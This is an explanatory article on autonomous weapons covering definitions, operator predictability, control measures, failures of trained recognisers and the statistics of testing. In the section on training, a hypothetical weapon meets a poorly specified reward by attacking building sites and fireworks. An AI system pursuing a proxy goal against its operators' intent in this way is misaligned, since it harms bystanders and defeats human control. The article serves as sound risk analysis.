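# Autonomous weapons: complexity, predictability and limits on area, targets and munitions

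## What an autonomous weapon is and what its operator must predict

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a crew to deal with one at a time. The operator decides where and when the weapon will run and broadly what it may attack, but does not pick the particular target. The operator must therefore predict what the weapon will do in surroundings they may be unable to observe, and when it is likely to go wrong.

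Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that 49 of these met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Most protected ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, and nearly all had a person watching them. Newer weapons do not always follow this pattern. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed a loitering munition called the V2U in February 2025. A loitering munition is a single-use flying weapon that circles an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the attack. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the V2U can reportedly do all of this without contact with an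 operator.

### Definitions by what the person does

Common definitions classify weapons by the human role in an engagement, meaning one attack by a weapon on one target. They come largely from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, according to *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where he works. That version referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the department had dropped the word "human", though an operator is still a person under the new wording. In 2026 the White House gave the department 90 days to review the directive; the definitions here come from the 2023 text.

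The standard example of an autonomous weapon is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s. It can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area for radar signals, and it dives into a radar when it finds one. Paul Scharre explains in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that its crew needs to know only the general area where enemy radars are likely to be.

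A supervised autonomous weapon also selects and attacks targets by itself, but a person watches it and can stop it. The US Patriot air defence system can work this way. In such weapons, sensors detect an incoming object and the software fires if the object's speed and path fall within set ranges, unless the crew stops it. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

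A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. HARM, an American missile that homes in on radars, is semi-autonomous, though people sometimes call it autonomous because it needs no instructions after launch. It flies for only about four and a half minutes with a narrow field of view, so the crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar, and if used properly, it hits the radar they intended.

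These boundaries are not always clear. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a specific tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether drones that then hunt for single tanks are still attacking the group a person selected. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) also points out that a supposedly remote-controlled weapon is in effect autonomous if its operator rubber-stamps the machine's choices. A weapon's category therefore depends on what its operator does in practice, which its specifications do not always show.

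Whether a weapon is autonomous does not depend on how sophisticated it is. The simplest sea mine explodes when a hull touches it. Nobody chooses the ship, so the mine meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, even though it is very easy to understand. The ICRC notes that the US military's law of war manual describes mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons", although the directive leaves them outside its scope, according to a catalogue summary by GlobalSpec. Conversely, an armed drone may use elaborate software for flight and navigation while a person controls every decision about targets. Scharre treats autonomy and complexity as independent properties. Autonomy takes the choice of target away from the person, while complexity makes it harder for the person to foresee what that choice will be.

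### Control without constant supervision

Scharre uses everyday machines, such as a thermostat whose owner learns only on coming home whether it worked properly, to ask what control can mean when nobody is supervising in real time. His answer has two components. The operator must be able to predict accurately how the system will behave in the environment where it will work, including its limitations and the conditions under which it will fail, so that they can keep the weapon out of places where it would perform badly. The operator must also be able to correct the system when it departs from what they intended, to limit the harm if the prediction turns out to be wrong.

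Failure here means any behaviour contrary to the operator's intentions, whether the cause is a broken part, a software bug, an enemy hacker or an unforeseen feature of the surroundings. The most important failure in a weapon is an unintended engagement, which is an attack that harms people or objects the operator did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The Department of Defense judges what is unacceptable by the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. A weapon can therefore work exactly as its engineers built it and still produce an unintended engagement. Scharre imagines an armed drone that, while on patrol during a crisis, fires on a genuine enemy target when its operators did not want to start a fight.

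He divides the risk into two quantities. The probability of failure is the likelihood that the weapon, in a particular environment, will behave in a way its operator did not intend. The damage potential is the harm a failing weapon could do before someone stops it or it runs out of time or ammunition. It depends on what the weapon attacks, how destructive each attack is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long people take to notice the fault and intervene. For example, a weapon that makes *r* attacks a minute, carries *m* missiles and runs for *d* minutes before anyone halts it can make roughly *r × d* wrong attacks, and never more than *m*. A weapon with ten missiles that attacks once a minute can therefore make about three wrong attacks if its operator needs three minutes to stop it, and ten if the radio link is down and the operator cannot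 stop it.

Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons to isolate the effect of the human role. The weapons could share the same seeker and the same fault, a tendency to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. HARM could hit a wrong object only if it lay inside the seeker's narrow view during the missile's short flight, and the crew can stop firing after a bad shot. A Harpy can also destroy only one object, but it searches a wide area for hours, so it can reach many more wrong objects, and the crew may be unable to recall Harpies already in the air.

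The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. The first asks a person to approve each target. That person might miss the first error but could then stop further attacks. The second needs no approval and could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps over thousands of miles and 8 to 24 hours of flight.

Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons inherently have a higher damage potential than equivalent semi-autonomous weapons. The argument is strong, but it assumes, as he acknowledges, that the person in the semi-autonomous case has enough information to make a real decision. Without that, much of the difference disappears. Scharre allows that autonomous weapons may fail less often than weapons under human control, but he worries about how bad a failure could be. The potential harm grows with the number of weapons in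 use, because a flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every copy, whereas thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. He therefore asks commanders to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of one type operating at once.

### Predicting the mechanism and predicting the outcome

The ICRC distinguishes between two senses of predictability. In the narrow sense, it means knowing the process by which a system carries out its task. In the broad sense, it means knowing what will result from activating the system in a particular situation. An operator can be good at one kind of prediction and unable to make the other. The ICRC treats reliability, which is a measure of how consistently the system works without failing, as separate from both.

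An anti-personnel landmine may go off every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it reliable and predictable in the narrow sense. It is still highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because nobody knows who will step on it, or when. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering munitions that attack radars. Such a weapon might attack only one specific type of radar signal, without fail, but its user still does not know which radar it will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be next to the target.

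By this reasoning every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree, since its surroundings trigger it. Scharre, however, says it is a misunderstanding to call complex autonomous systems unpredictable. He argues that they may behave predictably and safely in most conditions, but that nobody can confirm this for all conditions. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Scharre is mainly concerned with how the machine will respond to a given situation, and the ICRC with which situation it will meet. An operator needs to know both. Better engineering and training can improve knowledge of the machine's responses, but a crew that understood the Harpy's seeker perfectly still wouldn't know whether a radar stands beside a hospital. The crew would have to learn more about the area or restrict where the weapon goes.

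### Three kinds of control measure, and who sets them

SIPRI and the ICRC held a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 on what human control should consist of in practice. In the report that followed, Boulanin and colleagues sorted the available measures into three kinds.

Some control measures restrict the weapon's parameters of use, meaning the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it may operate, and the effects of its munitions. They can include a fail-safe that makes the weapon shut down, return or destroy itself if it strays outside those bounds. Other measures control the environment, either by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out with an exclusion zone at sea or with fences and warnings on land. The remaining measures shape how people and the machine interact, chiefly by giving a trained supervisor the information, time and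 means to intervene.

The first two kinds mostly help an operator to predict, and supervision mostly helps to correct, although a fail-safe also corrects. The categories partly overlap. For example, a limit on the operating area (the geographic area in which the weapon may search for and attack targets) restricts the weapon, but its purpose is often to choose the surroundings.

Existing weapons usually combine several measures. Air defence crews, for example, use radar and radio to tell civilian aircraft and ships to stay away while the weapon is active. With mines, armies relied mostly on one kind of measure (signs, landmarks and fences) because no one can supervise a mine after laying it. These did too little to protect civilians, and a 1997 treaty prohibited anti-personnel mines. Boulanin and colleagues found no combination of measures that suits every case. If an enemy is likely to jam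 the radio link, for instance, supervision may fail when it is most needed, and the commander has to rely more on target restrictions and fail-safes.

Designers, crews or commanders can impose the same limit at different times. Designers can build it into the weapon. In its 2012 directive, for example, the Department of Defense required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle would not select new targets if it lost contact with its operator. A crew can set a limit before launch, for instance by entering the boundaries of an area or a time at which the weapon must stop. Commanders can also limit by order how the weapon is used, even if it is capable of more.

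Both design and orders seem to limit what the Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, do on their own. The drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves while an operator only supervises. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security attributes this to the system's design and standard operating procedure.

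An order can be given quickly and withdrawn as quickly under pressure. A built-in limit is harder to get around, but it is not permanent. The ICRC warns that a software upgrade alone could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. Designers also have to guess, perhaps years ahead, at conditions that a commander may be able to check on the day. For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues insist that human decisions at earlier stages cannot replace control measures at the point of use.

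Every limit also makes a weapon less useful in some way. Suppose an air force wants to destroy mobile missile launchers. A munition that homes in on one radar signal is easy to predict, but useless once the enemy switches the radar off. A more complex munition that recognises launchers by camera can find one with its radar off, but its operator can no longer list everything else the software might classify as a launcher, perhaps a fuel tanker or a mobile crane. The commander can recover some certainty by confining the munition to a stretch of empty desert for twenty minutes, but it will then miss a launcher that has already driven into the next valley.

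## Why more complex weapons are harder to predict

The radar-homing munition and the camera-guided one lie at different points on a rough scale of complexity that Scharre describes. People tend to call a machine automatic if it reacts to a simple threshold, automated if it follows many rules, and autonomous, in a narrower sense of the word, if it learns. The borders between these categories are vague, but the more complex a weapon is, the less its operator can foresee what it will do.

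### From a threshold to a trained network

A contact mine responds only to pressure. Anyone who knows its threshold can predict what it will do at any pressure, and can list most of the ways it might fail, such as a corroded trigger or damp explosive.

An air defence weapon might check an object's speed, height, direction and radio identification before it fires. An engineer can trace any one decision back to the rules behind it, and the crew can learn how the weapon treats typical missiles and aircraft. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions make just over a million combinations, and thirty make more than a billion. The crew can work out what the weapon will do in any given case, but nobody will think of every case.

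Engineers train a neural network instead of writing rules of this kind for it. They show it many labelled examples and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. Once training stops, the network will normally give the same answer for the same image, so it isn't random. But people cannot read the numbers as a description of a target, and even the designers may be unable to say what the network responds to, which is why Scharre calls it a black box. The operator knows how often the network was right in tests and can reasonably hope that it will do about as well on similar images, though much depends on what counts as similar.

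The Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace, can reportedly lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency, using a network trained on more than 800,000 frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is about four to nine hours of film, and they question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair because, as they concede, the developers probably chose the frames carefully, and well-chosen stills can be far more varied than a few hours of film. Still, a crew cannot tell from the number alone whether the frames include snow, smoke or a tank under netting.

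Training can also shape how a machine acts. The German company Helsing trained its Centaur software by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with a reward for success, and then let it fly a Saab Gripen fighter, with a person on board to supervise, against a piloted one. An operator who hands over the whole plan of attack to such software has to foresee its manoeuvres as well as its targets. The reward may also be a poor stand-in for what the operator wants, so the software could meet its stated goal while doing something no soldier would. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, imagine a weapon that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire and starts attacking building sites and fireworks.

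A weapon that kept learning in service would be even harder to predict. The ethicist Wendell Wallach addressed this in 2016 before the states that negotiate about autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016), he argued that each new task or strategy learned can change how the whole system behaves, so nobody could retest it fast enough. If engineers freeze the network before deployment, the weapon at least runs the same software they tested. Existing treaties do not distinguish conventional autonomous weapons from those built on modern AI, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025).

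### Faults, interactions and enemies

Some surprises come from mistakes in the code. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those low rates it would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the space shuttle's errors to zero, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers checked them laboriously. Most errors in a large program never matter, so these totals are only a crude guide to danger, but a commander should assume that some faults remain. Wallach points out that each correction or new feature can also change the system's behaviour in ways that only another round of testing would reveal.

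A weapon can also fail when every part works as intended. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten components form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) described the effects on operators in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). In complex systems many components share connections, so a crew may see that something has failed but be unable to tell which part is responsible. Operators cannot see some feedback loops from the control panel and can only infer that they exist.

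A weapon's surroundings add further combinations. In February 2007, American F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan, on the aircraft's first deployment abroad, when their computers failed at the international date line. The jets carried 1.7 million lines of code, but according to Time none of it covered the crossing. Navigation failed and communications suffered. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) reports that several pilots tried to restart the system without success. The jets followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had a software patch within 48 hours.

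Accounts differ on how serious this was. Scharre, who relies on a retired general's remarks on CNN, writes that eight jets lost all their onboard computers and came close to catastrophe. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) reports that the Air Force at first called it "a minor issue", and The Honolulu Advertiser later put the number of jets at six. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* suggests the trigger was the jump from western to eastern longitude, not the change of date. The Air Force declined to give the cause.

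In every version of events, the developers overlooked the International Date Line, which is marked on every world map. They could easily have tested a crossing if anyone had thought of it. The pilots could see that something was wrong and follow a tanker home. An aircraft without a crew would have needed a fallback that still worked after a fault its designers had not imagined.

Complexity can also confuse people who know the machine well. In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was over the Atlantic when its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disengaged. Within eleven seconds the pilots had correctly identified the loss of the airspeed readings, and the aircraft was flying normally at a safe height. But they still misread what it was doing and made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames poor displays and opaque automation, and thinks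 a simpler aircraft would probably not have confused the pilots. His claim about a simpler aircraft is difficult to verify, and he also calls the pilots' errors inexplicable.

Finally, an enemy will try to make the weapon fail. Scharre distinguishes hacking from spoofing (sending false data) and "behavioural hacking" (exploiting the weapon's predictable behaviour). In 2015 two hackers showed that they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. A weapon with more software has more places where an enemy can look for such a weakness. UNIDIR also lists jamming and the use of civilians as shields among the possible causes of failure.

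Unlike bad weather, an enemy can adapt to a weapon's weaknesses. An opponent who learns that netting confuses a seeker will put up more netting, so a failure rate measured in exercises can be too low for war. Simple weapons are vulnerable too, because a weapon that is easy for its own side to predict can also be easy for the enemy to predict. For example, a radar crew that knows exactly what a homing munition responds to can place a decoy transmitter away from the radar.

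### Why trained recognisers fail in unfamiliar ways

In training, a recogniser comes to rely on whatever pattern best separates the labels in its examples, which need not be the pattern a person would use. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune demonstrated this early on in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used computer searches to create images that networks good at classifying images would label with high confidence. One method changed images by trial and error, keeping changes that raised the confidence, while another calculated which pixel changes would raise it. The resulting "fooling images" looked to people like static or wavy lines, yet the networks identified them as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence.

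The study used old networks and images found by deliberate search, so it is weak evidence of how often a weapon would meet such an image by chance. But it shows that software can make mistakes a person would not. A soldier might expect software to confuse a tank with another tracked vehicle, because people do that, but would not expect it to classify static as a lion. An operator's sense of what could be mistaken for a target is therefore a poor guide to the software's errors, and a high confidence score does not rule out this sort of mistake.

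More recent work on military and aerial images shows the same reliance on the wrong cues. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) studied synthetic aperture radar, which can make images of the ground through cloud and at night. For more than 25 years researchers have tested recognisers on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks get about 99% right. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a frame of background, and trained and tested a network on these frames. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A score of 99% is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned what a tank looks like. The result does not prove that an ordinary network ignores the vehicle, since Shaya's network also scored 98.5% with most of the background removed.

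Developers can easily miss this problem because they usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, as Colijn and Podar describe. Both sets then share the same fields, seasons and sensors. Shaya tested the effect of changing the place, using a newer set of radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models. A network trained on two simple scenes was right 96.8% of the time on new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from three new, cluttered scenes. Blanking out the surroundings raised accuracy in the cluttered scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network, but most of the drop remained. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, and a weapon that only had to do the latter might lose less accuracy.

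In Shaya's test, training on more radar data did not reduce reliance on the background. A network already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background slightly more than one first trained on ordinary photographs, and it scored 16.8% in the new scenes.

Accuracy also falls as the radar's viewing angle moves away from those used in training. When the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, average accuracy was 57%. At 30 degrees it was 39%, and at 45 degrees 26%. Shaya then found that giving the network images at the test angle for only some vehicle types made it worse at recognising the rest. When 30 types had such images and the other ten did not, accuracy on those ten was 9.0% at a gap of 45 degrees, compared with 22.4% when no type had them. The network mislabelled almost nine in ten images of the ten types as one of the other 30, with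 no indication of uncertainty. A weapon using such a network could attack an unfamiliar civilian lorry because it was misidentified as a familiar military one.

Camouflage causes a similar drop. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 out of 100 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, on a measure that combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly. The photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground in which a person could still see the vehicle clearly, so the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart, and the view from a drone would pose other problems.

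The researchers then used image-editing AI to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. The score rose to 69.9 on camouflaged vehicles without falling on the others. Retraining can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, but only if someone knows what the enemy's camouflage looks like. The AI imitated foliage and netting well but was poor at imitating multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The retrained detector was no better than the original at finding vehicles with that kind of camouflage.

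Defences against deliberately deceptive images have a similar limit. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a training method for aerial detectors. With this training, confidence was 0.73 and 0.71 under two kinds of attack, down from 0.90 on clean images but still above the usual detection threshold of 0.50. In other tests, confidence fell to between 0.48 and 0.66. The researchers chose the attacks, and an enemy could try others.

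Aerial vehicle detectors trained in one region often do badly in another, where the roads, vehicles and light are different (*Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, 2025). In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) compared 35 detectors for finding landmines on the surface. Most of the images came from Italy, and the test of unfamiliar conditions used images from the United States. The best score fell from 0.908 to 0.799 in the unfamiliar conditions. A different detector also came top, so a buyer relying on the familiar test would have chosen the wrong one for the new setting. Even the best detector on the US images missed about a third of the mines.

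Lekhak and colleagues also found that the original dataset had swapped the labels for the two types of mine in the American images. Correcting this raised the scores of one family of detectors on those images by about 25 percentage points. Some reported failures in new conditions may therefore be due to errors in the test data. Even so, the drops in these studies are large and occur across several kinds of sensor and target, so bad labels probably don't explain them all.

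Conditions also change during a war. Colijn and Podar give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, which makes a network trained on the old ones less accurate even though the network itself is the same. One remedy is software that detects when incoming images no longer resemble the training data and issues a warning. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge such software by its speed as well as its accuracy. Speed matters for a loitering munition that dives within seconds of finding a target, because a correct warning a minute later would come too late.

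### Normal accidents and the reply to them

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two properties. Their parts interact in complex, unplanned ways that operators often cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning there is so little slack between events that a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow thought the danger came from the combination. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple enough to follow, and a university usually has time to sort out its many unexpected interactions.

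His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to discover the open one. Each fault was ordinary, but no sensible inspector would have predicted the combination.

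Scharre applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons, and UNIDIR also expects at least some of them to be both complex and tightly coupled. Part of Scharre's argument is about the number of encounters, and it applies to any weapon that can fail, including a very simple one. If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a wrong attack at each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack in a million encounters is about 63%. Perrow's theory adds that in a complex system people may not know the chance of failure, because they have not thought of the combination of events that would cause it.

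Researchers at Berkeley objected that some organisations run dangerous and complicated technology for years with remarkably few disasters. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described one example, American aircraft carriers, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). The crews trained constantly, checked one another's work, and kept spare people and equipment. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flights if they saw a danger. Perrow had argued that tight coupling calls for strict central control while complexity calls for local judgement, and that no organisation can have both. The carriers seemed to manage both by moving authority to the people nearest the problem when the pace rose.

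The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The organisation running them had every reason to be careful, yet Sagan found a series of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. Spare equipment, for instance, protects against independent failures but not against failures with a shared cause. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the resulting tsunami flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. Perrow's critics can fairly object that the word "inevitable" makes his theory hard to refute, since a long run without accidents may only mean the accident has not happened yet.

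High-reliability methods suit the work before a weapon is launched, such as maintenance, planning and keeping target data up to date, but they are less useful after launch. Carrier crews land aircraft every day, see their near misses and can stop the next landing. But an army may fire a particular loitering munition only in wartime, may never learn what it hit, and often has nobody able to stop the attack. Perrow's theory fits this stage better, especially for networked air defences. In 2003, for example, a Patriot battery shot down an American fighter after a false missile track combined with a firing mode its crew had misunderstood.

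The theory does not fit every autonomous weapon. A contact mine is very tightly coupled, since it explodes at a touch, but its workings are too simple to produce the hidden interactions Perrow described. Designers can also loosen a weapon's coupling by adding a delay before each attack or requiring confirmation from a second sensor, which gives people or software more chance to catch an error. Perrow allowed for radical redesign as an alternative to living with the risk or shutting the system down.

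### A good average with an unknown edge

A complex weapon may still behave well in most conditions, in Scharre's view, but a good average can hide where those conditions end, as Shaya's figures for radar recognition show. Suppose a weapon's recogniser is right 96.8% of the time in familiar scenes and 22.8% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and one mission in a hundred is in an unfamiliar scene. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 96.8 + 0.01 × 22.8, or about 96.1%, which is hardly lower than the familiar figure. But a commander on the unfamiliar mission will have a weapon that is wrong more than three times out of four.

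Let *S* stand for all the conditions in which a weapon behaves as its operator intends, and *K* for the part of *S* in which people have good grounds to expect this. *K* covers almost all of a simple weapon's small *S*, but only part of a complex weapon's *S*, which may be far larger. The commander of a complex weapon can stay inside *K* and give up some of what the weapon can do, or go beyond *K* without knowing how much further *S* extends. Wallach defines predictability as expected behaviour within the task limits for which a system is designed, which helps a commander only if somebody knows those limits. He also warns that learning can make a weapon more accurate at a particular task but less predictable overall, which in these terms means that *S* has grown more than *K*.

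People can sometimes tell easily when a system is operating outside the conditions it was trained on. The angle from which a radar images a vehicle is always recorded, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the angles in the training library and passing the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. This requires no improvement to the network, and it works because a single number describes the change. Clutter or unusual camouflage is much harder to measure, and nobody can set a threshold for a condition they have not thought of.

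There is also a good case for complexity, since simple weapons fail too, often because they are simple. A contact mine cannot distinguish a ferry from a warship, and a munition that responds only to a radar signal cannot detect an ambulance parked beside the transmitter. More sophisticated software could account for these differences, and Scharre accepts that greater intelligence is one possible remedy for what he calls brittleness, a machine's inability to cope with anything outside its instructions. He also points to autopilots, which have made flying safer.

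Whether fewer failures justify less predictability depends largely on whether a commander can avoid the simple weapon's failures. One weapon might fail in 10% of situations, all easy to recognise in advance, while another fails in 1% that nobody can recognise. A careful commander can avoid almost all unintended engagements with the first by not using it in the situations where it fails, but cannot do this with the second. This advantage disappears if nobody can hold the weapon back. A mine left in a shipping lane for years will meet ferries as well as warships, and its owner cannot stop it from hitting the ferries, however well they understand its trigger. A mine that recognised most ferries would be harder to predict but would probably sink fewer of them.

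## What testing can show about rare failures

Suppose a navy wants to know how often a sophisticated sea mine would mistake a ferry for a warship. Its testers could expose the mine's sensors to 1,000 ferries and count the mistakes. If the mine makes 50, the estimated failure rate is 5%, and the true rate probably lies between about 4% and 6.5%. This method works well for common failures, but a mistake that happens once in 10,000 ferries has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a test with 300 ferries, so the testers will most likely see no mistakes.

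### What a clean record supports

A test record with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually set the limit at the failure rate that would make a clean record only 5% likely, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

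With 300 trials and no failures, this 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95% means that a weapon whose true failure rate was 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the trials cannot show that. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

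Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how many objects the weapon will examine. If it examines a hundred civilian vehicles, a 1% error rate makes at least one mistaken attack more likely than not. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is only about 1%, but an army needs a hundred times as many error-free trials to show that the rate is that low.

Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites a RAND Corporation calculation that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This follows from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by that death rate is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock of RAND concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that the fleets of the time would need decades or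 even centuries to drive far enough. Most armies in peacetime cannot keep collecting data from a weapon in service, as car companies can from their cars.

Aviation standards are stricter still. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure. Littlewood similarly argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only fairly modest claims about software reliability.

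Few people would demand a one-in-a-billion chance of failure from a weapon, and the testing time needed also depends on how often the software has to respond. Butler and Finelli's flight software takes ten inputs a second. By their calculation, software that took one input a month could meet the same standard after about 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They add that testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes much longer than running the software. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubted that they could in every case. A weapon that makes a handful of decisions per mission seems a better candidate for this than a flight computer.

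The 3/*n* rule also rests on assumptions that weapon tests can easily violate. The trials must be independent, and a thousand video frames from one flight past one lorry are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Testers must also notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a trial that reported none. If testers notice only half of a weapon's failures, 300 trials with no noticed failures support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%.

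### How conditions multiply

The trials must also match the conditions in which the weapon will fight. The rule applies separately to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a particular age or sex. If only three of the 300 clean trials took place in snow, they are compatible with a failure rate in snow of up to 63%. This figure comes from the full equation, because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials.

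Snow is only one factor. If every factor has two settings, such as day or night and smoke or clear air, ten factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty give just over a million, as with the air defence weapon's rules. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% in every combination, testers would need 307,200 trials without a failure for ten factors and almost 315 million for twenty. At one trial a minute, around the clock, testing would take seven months for ten factors and about 600 years for twenty.

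Real weapons face more than twenty factors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists many, including sun angle, surface hardness, wildlife and bystanders, and estimates that they can combine in billions to trillions of ways.

Testers choose a sample of combinations that will teach them as much as possible, rather than testing every one. For twenty yes-or-no factors, eight well-chosen trials are enough to include every combination of settings for any two factors. These trials would reveal a failure that smoke and a low sun always cause together, but they could miss one that also requires snow. Testers also learn little about failures that happen only some of the time if they try each pairing just once or twice.

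Testers have to infer how a weapon will perform in conditions that fall between the ones they sampled. Engineers who have fired a rocket motor at −20°C and at 40°C can use physics to estimate its thrust at 10°C, but they have no comparable theory for a neural network. The Department of Defense warns that the output of machine-learning systems often changes chaotically when the input changes slightly, so good results on either side of a condition are only weak evidence that the system will work well in that condition.

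### How limits help, and the factor nobody listed

Limits on use reduce the number of combinations that matter. Each yes-or-no factor that a commander fixes halves that number, so fixing ten of twenty factors reduces a million combinations to 1,024. For example, the commander might allow attacks only by day, in dry weather, over open ground and from one height. The 600-year test programme then shrinks to seven months, and sampling can shorten it further. The limits don't improve the weapon, which may still fail badly at night or in snow, but nobody needs to know how it fails in those conditions as long as the limits hold.

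This works only for factors that the commander can fix or check. A commander can easily restrict a weapon to daylight, but cannot control whether the enemy uses decoys.

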